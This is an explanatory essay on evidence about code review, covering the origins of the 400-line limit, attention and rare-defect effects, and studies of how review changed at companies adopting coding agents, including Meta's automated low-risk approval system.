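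Merge times are also consistent with reviewers missing more in larger changes. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found no relationship between the size of a pull request and the time it took to merge. If a 1,000-line request merges as quickly as a 100-line one, it gets a tenth as much time per line. But most of that time could be spent waiting, so this is weak evidence about how carefully anybody read the code.

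### Bugs that appear after release

Researchers can also count missed defects by looking at which parts of a program need repairs later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* for four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and the image-processing tools VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of source files), they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They then tested whether components with more thorough review had fewer of these defects, controlling for size, complexity, earlier defects and the number of contributors.

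They began with coverage, the share of changes that had been reviewed. Components with higher coverage tended to have fewer later defects, but the relationship was significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one later defect in a typical component if fewer than 60% of its changes had been reviewed. Some of the worst components belonged to a serial port module that developers had started in an experimental area with lax rules. Coverage there never exceeded 10%, but the code was also new, so low coverage may not have been the only reason for its problems.

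Reviewing every change to a component did not guarantee that it would be free of defects. Of the 254 components in Qt 5.0 that later had defects, 87% had passed every change through review, only slightly below the 90% for all components in the release.

McIntosh and colleagues then examined how seriously people had reviewed changes in fully reviewed components. They dropped VTK because too few of its components qualified. In all three remaining releases, components where a high share of changes received no discussion had more later defects. Hasty review was significantly associated with defects only in Qt 5.1. The researchers counted a review as hasty if the time between upload and approval implied a speed above 200 lines an hour, a threshold they took from Kemerer and Paulk. Lowering the threshold to 100 lines an hour made little difference. This measure can miss many rushed reviews, because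 someone might open a change two days after the upload and approve it within a minute.

These results didn't hold up well when Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, using the same Qt data and adding six releases of Google's Chrome browser. The importance of each review measure depended on the release and on which other variables the researchers included. Haste was no longer significant in Qt 5.1, and it was significant in three of the six Chrome releases. Leaving out all the review measures hardly changed the models' fit. For Qt 5.0, the model explained 62% of the variation in later defects with them and 61% without.

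Krutauz and colleagues then used Bayesian networks, which map how the variables relate to each other, and found no direct link between review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files continue to have more. The apparent harm from reviews without discussion could therefore come largely from the history of the code. In discussion with the researchers, McIntosh agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

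These findings don't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review for every change and its data can't show what would happen without one. The measures are also crude, since they record when somebody approved a change and not how long they spent reading it. The case that haste leads to missed defects has to rest mainly on Kemerer and Paulk, who studied small programs reviewed by the people who wrote them.

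### How the 400-line limit spread

Smart Bear's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a white paper that also promotes Code Collaborator, makes the most specific claim about detection. It says a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should have a "70-90% yield", meaning that the reviewer would find seven to nine of every ten defects. Calculating that yield requires a count of the defects present, which the white paper does not give. It defines density by the defects found, "not how many there are". The programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's study worked at a slower pace and found only a little over half of their code defects. Another analysis of Personal Software Process courses, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), found that design reviews caught 53% of design-stage defects.

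The white paper also states that defect density is almost zero after 400 lines. At Lucent, the median code review covered 1,450 lines, excluding comments, and the median number of defects found was 14. Reviews there took a median of eight person-hours, including the meeting, which is much more time than most people spend on a pull request. The Lucent reviews show that people can keep finding defects well past 400 lines if they have enough time.

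Microsoft's data don't show a limit at 400 lines either. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that reviews with more files had a smaller share of comments that the change's author judged useful, but the decline became noticeable only at 20 or more changed files. This doesn't measure detection, since a reviewer could make only useful comments and still miss the worst bug. The result does suggest that feedback gets worse in very large changes, and the measure has the advantage of not being divided by the number of lines.

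The paper's title comes from a different finding, that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned maintainability. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, objects that this percentage doesn't measure the detection rate. Reviewers who found every bug but also made many remarks about naming and style would get a low percentage too. If a review has four comments on average, 15% is 0.6 possible defects per review, which is not a failure to find bugs. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to the Cisco chart, because the number of defects found per line doesn't measure what reviewers missed either.

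A newer source for the limit, Duerschmid's online textbook chapter *Modern Code Review*, presents a "400-Line Rule" and credits a 2025 study of 212,687 pull requests with finding that reviewers detect 66% to 75% of all defects in requests of 200 to 400 lines. The abstract of that study, *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), has no result on defects detected by size. It describes how the researchers had language models score the quality of the pull requests, which came from 82 open-source projects, on six software engineering competencies, and tested how well AI could rewrite pull request descriptions.

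Even a correct figure of this kind wouldn't establish a size limit. If 70% of the defects that reviewers found were in changes of 200 to 400 lines, that might be because most of the code was in changes of that size. The figure doesn't measure what share of the defects in those changes reviewers found.

The Cisco data therefore don't justify treating 400 lines as a point where review stops working. A 400-line limit may still be a sensible rule for a team, because a change that size is short enough to read in a morning and easy enough to reverse.

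### Applying the evidence to agents' code

In all these studies, people reviewed human-written code. The finding most likely to apply to agents' code is that reviewers scrutinize each line less as changes grow, because this depends on the reviewer's time and not on who wrote the code. Brodzinski's *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* describes a team whose average pull request grew from 232 lines to 817, and the median from 66 to 210. If reviewers kept spending the same time on each request, the time per line for an average-sized request would fall by more than 70%. Brodzinski infers from the Cisco chart that reviewers now overlook more problems. That is plausible, but the chart can't show it, and the drop in time per line is a better reason to expect it.

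Splitting an agent's 1,000-line change into five 200-line changes does not reduce the total reading time. At 200 lines an hour, the review still takes five hours. If the team has only one hour, each line gets as little attention as before. Splitting helps if it persuades people to spend more time reviewing, or if shorter sessions keep them alert. It can also make the change easier to understand, provided the pieces make sense separately.

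The recommended speed of 200 lines an hour may not carry over to reviewing an agent's code. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers knew what their code was meant to do, while an agent's reviewer may have to work that out first. A fresh reader might also notice mistakes that an author would overlook, so not having written the code could help or hurt. Familiarity with the surrounding code helps. At Microsoft, code authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the codebase, compared with about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. A reviewer who receives agents' changes from all over a system will often be new to the code.

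Agents nearly always describe their changes, much as Cisco's authors did in their notes. If Smart Bear was right about why the notes worked, the benefit came from authors rereading their own code and fixing it before anybody else looked. An agent can write a fluent description without rereading and fixing its code. Conley saw a risk that reviewers would follow the author's explanation instead of questioning it, and that risk also applies when the author is an agent.

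We also don't know how the number of defects per line changes with size in agents' code. A long change might consist mostly of simple tests and repetitive code, in which case reviewers would find few defects per line because there are few to find. It might also contain several parts that each work but make different assumptions, like the two files where one applies a discount before tax and the other after. We can't tell from acceptance rates, because a maintainer may reject a large change without finding a defect in it.

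## Why does attention fail on long reviews?

In the experiment reported in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), reviewers found 59% of the defects in a small change but only 35% in larger ones. The researchers had planted most of the defects and catalogued the rest, so these are real detection rates, unlike the Cisco figures. It is less clear whether the larger changes overloaded the reviewers or whether they just put less effort into them.

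### Planted defects in small and large changes

Fifty developers, nearly all professionals, completed the experiment. They reviewed changes to an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on, and took as long as they liked. Everyone started with a 31-line change containing three defects. They then reviewed a 233-line change with ten defects and a 490-line change with nine, in random order.

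Some defects are harder to spot than others, so the researchers also compared a single kind, a function call with two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it in the small change 76% of the time. When the 490-line change came next, only 9 of 25 reviewers (36%) caught a mistake of the same kind. A difference in defects per line can't explain this gap, because the comparison measures how often people found one particular mistake. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could have played a part, but about as many reviewers caught the mistake (10 of 25) when the 490-line change came last.

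People spent much less time per line on the larger changes. They averaged 8.5 minutes on the small change, 27 on the 233-line one and 24 on the 490-line one, or about 220, 520 and 1,230 lines an hour. The time for the small change includes getting used to the review tool, and much of the longest change was code that had only moved. Still, the slowest pace is close to the one at which Kemerer and Paulk's programmers found just over half of their code defects, and the fastest is about six times that. Across all three reviews, people found roughly one more defect for every 15 extra minutes they spent, though some of that time would have gone on writing up the defects.

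Baum and colleagues suspected that large changes overload working memory, the short-term store people use to combine pieces of information. They measured working memory in 45 of the reviewers by having them remember letters while doing arithmetic. Reviewers with higher scores found somewhat more of the defects that required combining several parts of the code (a rank correlation of 0.24). In the online shop, such a defect would be one file applying a discount before tax and another applying it after. For defects visible in one place, the correlation was about zero.

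If overload caused the drop on larger changes, people with low scores should have had the largest drop. The data showed no clear evidence of this, and the researchers could not rule out that people had tried less hard. The two causes call for different remedies. Presenting the code better might relieve overload, but it would do little to help a reviewer who has decided to spend 25 minutes however long the change is.

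The experiment also tested presentation directly by placing related pieces of code together for some reviews and apart for others. When the pieces were grouped by file, reviewers found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the better order and 5.5 with the worse one. That comparison included only 18 people, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other comparisons gave even weaker evidence of an effect.

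### Later files and smaller pull requests

Reviewers can miss a bug just because it is in the last file they see. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

One bug was in a discount calculation. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave level 2 no discount. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower. The other bug charged British customers too much for shipping. It was found by 52% of people when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

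Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not notice when their attention declines.

The same pattern appears in ordinary projects. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after they controlled for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. In slides on reviewers' behaviour, Bacchelli (2022) reports that more than half of reviews began with the first file shown. GitHub sorts files alphabetically, so in the discount-code request a reviewer would probably read a file called "checkout" more attentively than one called "tax", even if "tax" were riskier.

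Splitting a change into smaller pull requests would put each part at the top of its own review. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested splitting in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants first added three features to a small arcade game to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, with three planted defects. The change added a new behaviour for one of the game's enemies and reorganised existing code. Half the participants got both parts in one pull request, and the others got them separately.

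Splitting the request did not help participants find defects. The 14 people with the single request together found 20 of a possible 42 defects, and the 14 with two requests found 17. Both groups took about 14 minutes. The clearest benefit was a drop in false alarms from six to one. Participants with split requests also suggested more improvements, 19 compared with 7, but that difference was not statistically significant.

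The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate benefit. The undivided change was also short enough to read in one sitting, so we can't infer from the result what would happen if an agent split 4,000 lines into ten requests.

### Longer sessions

In an experiment on how attention declines over time, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer move in regular steps and report the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, describes how people detected fewer double steps after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention did not.

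Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become less willing to report something doubtful. Early experiments supported both explanations. A third explanation is that people stop looking for a while, perhaps because they are daydreaming, and miss signals of every kind. A tired code reviewer could fail in any of these ways. Asking reviewers to write down every doubt might help those who have become reluctant to comment, but it wouldn't help those who have stopped taking in the code.

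Mackworth's result does not transfer directly to code review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance tests use brief signals, while a medical scan stays in view until the person examining it moves on. Code also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who notices a lapse can reread the lines.

Reviewers may respond to fatigue by stopping sooner. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, people spent an average of 30 minutes on the first of the two larger changes and found 3.7 defects, then spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0, which is slightly more defects per hour. Smart Bear claims that effectiveness drops after about an hour, and programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* find reading AI code more draining than writing their own. Both suggest that fatigue matters, but neither measures how many defects it causes people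 to miss.

Carefully reviewing 4,000 lines from an agent would take 20 hours, far longer than laboratory reviews last. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, the median session lasted 84 minutes, including the questionnaires and memory test, and covered about 750 lines. Longer experiments are hard to run because participants leave. Even in this experiment, 37 people gave up during the larger reviews. They had less review practice on average and had done worse on the small change than those who finished, so the 35% detection rate comes from a fairly capable and persistent group. Fregnan and colleagues limited their change to five files partly because they expected participants to quit a longer one.

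We can't assume that the drop from 59% to 35% continues in a straight line to 4,000 lines. A reviewer at work would probably spread those 20 hours over a week or more. The breaks could restore attention, but the reviewer would also forget details between sessions, making defects that span several distant files harder to find. Most participants in these experiments were also new to the code and had no responsibility for it afterwards. A colleague who knew the system might do considerably better.

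### When defects become rare

These experiments also contain unusually many defects. One participant in the study by Baum and colleagues said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". This matters because people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

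Attention fails partly because people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a lower threshold for quitting, which leaves more of the image unexamined. It cites studies of radiologists in which more than a third of missed cancers were in areas the radiologist never looked at directly.

Mind wandering may be another reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups, which surprised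 the researchers. The measure relies on people's own reports, and searching for letters is much duller than reading code. But if the result holds more widely, the rare-target effect and the decline in attention over time are partly the same problem, because people's minds wander more during long stretches with nothing to find.

A better agent could therefore make each remaining defect harder to catch. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes from an older agent, 50% of which contain one defect, and later reviews 1,000 changes from a better agent, 1% of which contain one defect. The table uses the miss rates from the 2005 experiment and a review time of ten minutes per change.

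| | Older agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 500 | 10 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Defects missed | 35 | 3 |
| Defects found | 465 | 7 |
| Review time per defect found | 22 minutes | 24 hours |

Each defect from the better agent is more than four times as likely to get past the reviewer. The team still releases only 3 defects instead of 35, because the better agent produces one-fiftieth as many.

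The total number of missed defects could rise only if the agent improved a little and reviewers became much less careful. If reviewers now miss a share *m* of the defects, cutting defects by more than 1 − *m* would reduce the number missed even if reviewers then missed all of them. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers of the larger changes missed 65% of the defects, so an agent that made 35% fewer mistakes would leave no more defects in the released code, even with no review. At the 7% miss rate in the table, the cut would have to be 93%.

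This calculation holds the number of changes constant. If the better agent produced twelve times as many changes and the team reviewed them all, the team would miss 36 defects, about as many as before. The remaining defects might also be more serious. Reviewers who spent 24 hours finding a single defect would have reason to read less carefully, which could push the miss rate above 30%.

The percentages come from searches of pictures, so they illustrate the effect but don't predict how many bugs a code reviewer will miss. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect. Unlike them, code reviewers often find something to comment on, such as a confusing name, even when serious bugs are rare, but that may not protect them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to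 Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches naming problems could still miss a rare change that exposes customers' card numbers.

Some of the laboratory effect may come from answering too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last answer. Such slips seem less likely in a half-hour code review than in a search that takes seconds. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved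 detection, and they also increased false alarms.

### Code with an AI label

People might compensate by looking harder at code they know an AI wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt it had supposedly received. The same passages carried the label for some participants and not for others.

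The label made people look at the code for longer. They spent about 15 seconds, or 60%, longer on one 25-line passage, though the difference was negligible for very short passages. But the label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness because shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading and longer ones suggest skimming. Several participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had only spent more time on it.

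The extra time could still be useful. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in their own files, but did not measure whether participants found them. Participants may also have spent some of the time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they had used. Five treated it as a requirement to check against, seven as documentation, and two as both. Someone reviewing an agent's code can make this comparison only if the pull request includes the instructions.

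Reviewers' expectations of AI affected what they looked for. Those who trusted it more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend longer on an agent's code and still pay little attention to whether it did the right thing.

In a much larger experiment, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. They randomly described each piece's author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI statement had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments, but engineers rated the same code lower when told it came from a junior colleague.

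Earlier studies had found that reviewers marked people down for using AI. At a Chinese technology company, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of participants used AI to write code, which probably explains the difference. The researchers did not check how consistently participants noticed the statement. The statement described a person using a tool, so the result may not apply to code that an agent wrote alone.

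Equal ratings don't mean the engineers found equal numbers of bugs. Some left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment per review.

Both experiments tested the effect of a label, and people had written most or all of the code. Mistakes may be harder to spot in real AI code. Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complain that it looks clean and idiomatic even when it is wrong, so it lacks the untidiness that might make a reviewer suspicious. The twelve employees who judged a web agent's finished runs for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reviewed real AI output. They were wrong about a quarter of the time on runs that each took them less than four minutes to review.

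## What happened to review in companies that adopted coding agents?

Researchers running a review experiment decide how much code each person reads, but in a company the review queue grows whenever colleagues start using agents. Reviewers can then work longer, read less carefully, let changes wait or have software review some of them. Two large studies from 2026 found different results. At one company, people reviewed and commented on a smaller share of the changes, while at hundreds of other firms, reviews took longer and drew more comments.

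### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them merged per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; revised in November) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company also gave the researchers logs of when each developer used its two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code.

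Early AI users already opened far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured how each developer's output changed after they first used AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, to remove the effect of anything that affected everybody. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be about four extra pull requests a month. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started using AI at different times.

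The method assumes that the new users' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' if they had not started using AI. Their output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But that flat output can't rule out that some people started using AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44 pull requests, up from 21 in early 2025. Little changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept rising with use, and the main estimate is that AI had increased output about 1.5-fold by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two stricter methods reduced the average gain after adoption from 42% to 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level.

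This design works for the developers' output but not for the company's review process, because the company has only one review history, with no other to compare it to. He and colleagues therefore describe the trends in review without estimating how much AI caused. Still, it is hard to think of anything else that could have changed review so much in ten months.

### Who reviewed the extra pull requests

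The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many as before. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase in number didn't come from developers splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive human reviews, which include at least one comment written by a person, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approved the pull request without commenting, stayed at around half.

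Shares alone may not show how the amount of reviewing changed. For every 100 pull requests the company opened before the target, it was opening 310 by April 2026. The table applies the shares to these two totals. The resulting counts are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

| Human review | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
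| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so each reviewer commented on only slightly more. In the researchers' monthly figures, the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company's review capacity, meaning the amount of work its reviewers can examine to a given standard in a given time, seems to have grown only as fast as the number of reviewers. Nearly all pull requests beyond that capacity were approved without comment or merged with no human review.

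Someone who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully. AI reviewers may have raised the small problems that people used to point out, in which case fewer human comments would be no loss. Telling careful approvals from careless ones would require knowing how long people spent reading. Meta (2022) described such a measure on its engineering blog, "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change. Meta was trying to speed up reviews and wanted to notice if people began approving changes without reading them. The records that He and colleagues had include no such measure.

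Reviewers did not seem to approve AI-written code more readily than other code. The researchers compared pull requests that the company had labelled as attributed to AI with other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the target was set, the labelled ones received about 9% more human comments, took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, and were no less likely to get a human review. The decline in human review therefore appears to have affected all code at the company, although by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, which left few others for comparison.

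Review also slowed down, then appeared to recover. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than 66 hours from first commit to merge, but this threshold fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a substantive review, the threshold was about 63 hours before the growth in volume, peaked near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company became faster overall because it sent fewer changes through substantive review, which was slower.

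Part of the fall from 89% to 68% came from the company's decision, late in the period, to let some pull requests through with AI review and automatic approval. The fall therefore doesn't measure only how reviewers behave when they have too much to do.

### Steady reverts and missed defects

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. If lighter review had let many more bad changes through, that share should have risen. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality stayed the same. It could have fallen in several ways without affecting the share of reverts.

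Developers often repair a fault with new code instead of undoing the old. With AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. These fixes might have dealt with old bugs that nobody previously had time for, or with new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to determine which. Some of the increase may not be real, because AI tools write more regular pull request titles, which makes bug fixes easier to recognise.

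To look for new bugs more directly, the researchers checked what authors did in the week after merging a pull request. Those whose changes were AI-labelled were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check doesn't count fixes by other people, and the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files.

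Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, and a fault like the online shop's exposed card numbers is easier to miss when fewer people read the code.

Even a reliable revert rate would not show how customers were affected, because that depends on the number of faults rather than their share of pull requests. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold at this company. The revert rate could also stay the same if agents introduced fewer defects per change but reviewers missed a larger share of them.

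### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied a much larger group of companies. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software that managers use to track their engineering teams' work. Their design resembles the one already described but compares firms instead of individual developers. They look at how a firm changed after it adopted coding agents, relative to firms that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on how long it spends on steps such as security checks, legal approval and trials, which have little to do with how fast it was growing.

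The paper changed during the year, and its figures depend on the version. The August 4 version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. According to a programmer's essay, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), the November 14 version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), a German podcast episode about the study, gives the same sample size.

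The table's August output figures come from Chen and Stratton's paper, and all its November figures come from Woodruff's essay. The August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, so they deserve more caution.

| Change after adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
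| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +14%, borderline significance |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

In both versions of the paper, the number of finished tasks (entries that firms marked as resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work) rose much less than the amount of code. The August version could rule out an increase of more than 12%. The November estimate is slightly above that, probably because the two versions cover different firms and months.

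The November figure for review time covers the time from submission to approval. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer and that the review then took about 59% longer. In the August version, according to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, rising by 12 percentage points from 13%. Pull requests did not become significantly larger, so size doesn't explain the extra time.

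One explanation is that agents' first drafts are worse. In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can affect both how much code people write and how good it is, and poorer drafts need more correction. But stricter rules could have the same effect. One engineer told them that the company began requiring a senior colleague to approve all AI-written code after such code caused outages. A rule like that creates delays and extra requests even if the code is no worse than before.

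Firms also moved people from writing code to reviewing it. The November version estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, so if these figures are comparable, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Most of the 59% increase in review time would then be time when nobody was reading, for example because the reviewer was doing other work or the author was making corrections.

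Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. This is a better sign than a flat revert rate, because bug reports include faults that teams fix without reverting the code. Each developer also produced more code, so reports per pull request may have fallen. But as Woodruff points out, the study has no data on outages.

Woodruff had published an essay two days earlier claiming that most teams respond to large volumes of AI code by approving it without proper review. After reading the November version, Woodruff withdrew the claim and now thinks the typical firm reviews code more closely. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it shows that reviewers at these firms asked for more changes and wrote more comments on the average pull request, but not how many pull requests were approved unread.

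### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of extra work is probably the main reason. In Chen and Stratton's November estimates, firms had about a third more pull requests to review and put over 40% more labour into reviewing them. The company studied by He et al. had more than three times as many pull requests but only 50% more reviewers. A firm can absorb an extra third by reassigning people, but it can't easily triple its reviewing without neglecting its other work.

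These growth figures are not strictly comparable. The threefold increase is the company's total growth, including growth unrelated to AI, while Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of adoption across a whole firm, where some people may hardly use agents. The difference is still large enough to matter, but it may shrink. Their estimate of the effect on pull requests rose from 23% to 36% between the two versions of their paper, although the change in the sample may account for some of the rise.

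The companies also made different choices. The company that He and colleagues studied responded to the queue by approving some changes automatically, while at least one of Chen and Stratton's firms required more approval from senior staff. The researchers in the first study picked a company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, with a public target and no limit on spending, and they describe its gains in output as an upper bound. Chen and Stratton's firms all pay for software to monitor their engineering. Woodruff suspects that such firms are more disciplined than most, which would make thorough review more common among them.

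Some of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things. Suppose four pull requests in ten used to get three comments each, and now two in ten get eight each. The average rises from 1.2 comments to 1.6, even though half as many pull requests get any comments. Something like this may have happened at He and colleagues' company. After the target was set, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests rose substantially, while the share with a substantive review fell. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that review there had become more thorough.

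Time to approval also gives an incomplete picture, since it leaves out pull requests that nobody approves. AI tools may have written some of the comments in Chen and Stratton's study. By March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag, they wrote 23.3% of review comments at these firms. If the 35% increase includes AI comments, and AI tools wrote hardly any before, human comments per pull request rose by less than 5%.

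These measurement problems can't explain everything. The share of pull requests with requested changes nearly doubled, and a few long discussions could not raise that share as they could an average. Many of these firms therefore probably did review more strictly. The two studies also agree that a pull request takes longer when a person reviews it properly.

### Review delays at Meta

Meta's figures are closer to those from the single company. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes people merged contained 106% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents. Multiplied together, the two increases suggest about three times as much code per developer. If reviewers' hours had stayed the same and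 people still read everything, the time available for each line would have fallen by about two-thirds.

The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours also fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

The larger changes are a difference from Chen and Stratton's firms. Changes also became larger at the company that He and colleagues studied, though the median size increased less.

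Meta responded with RADAR, a system that merges some low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. It first excludes sensitive code, such as systems covered by financial-reporting law. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. Finally, a language model must classify every part of the change, with sufficient confidence, into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

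The risk limits depend on where a change came from. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify. The limit is 50% for some automated tools with a clean record over the previous 60 days. When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them.

Developers reverted these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems even if the automatic review contributes nothing. The lower rates are therefore weak evidence for skipping human review. A better test would randomly send some of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers.

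The same selection affects the reviews people still do. If software handles the easy changes, reviewers are left with harder ones, and their average review will take longer even if they work as before. This could be part of why substantive reviews at He and colleagues' company never returned to their earlier speed.

Adams and colleagues report that the median time a change spends waiting for and undergoing review was 35% shorter with RADAR. They also say that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by more than 330%. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean a ratio. They don't report Eyeball Time, so we can't tell whether Meta's reviewers used the time they saved to read the remaining changes more carefully.

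### What reviewers say about their work

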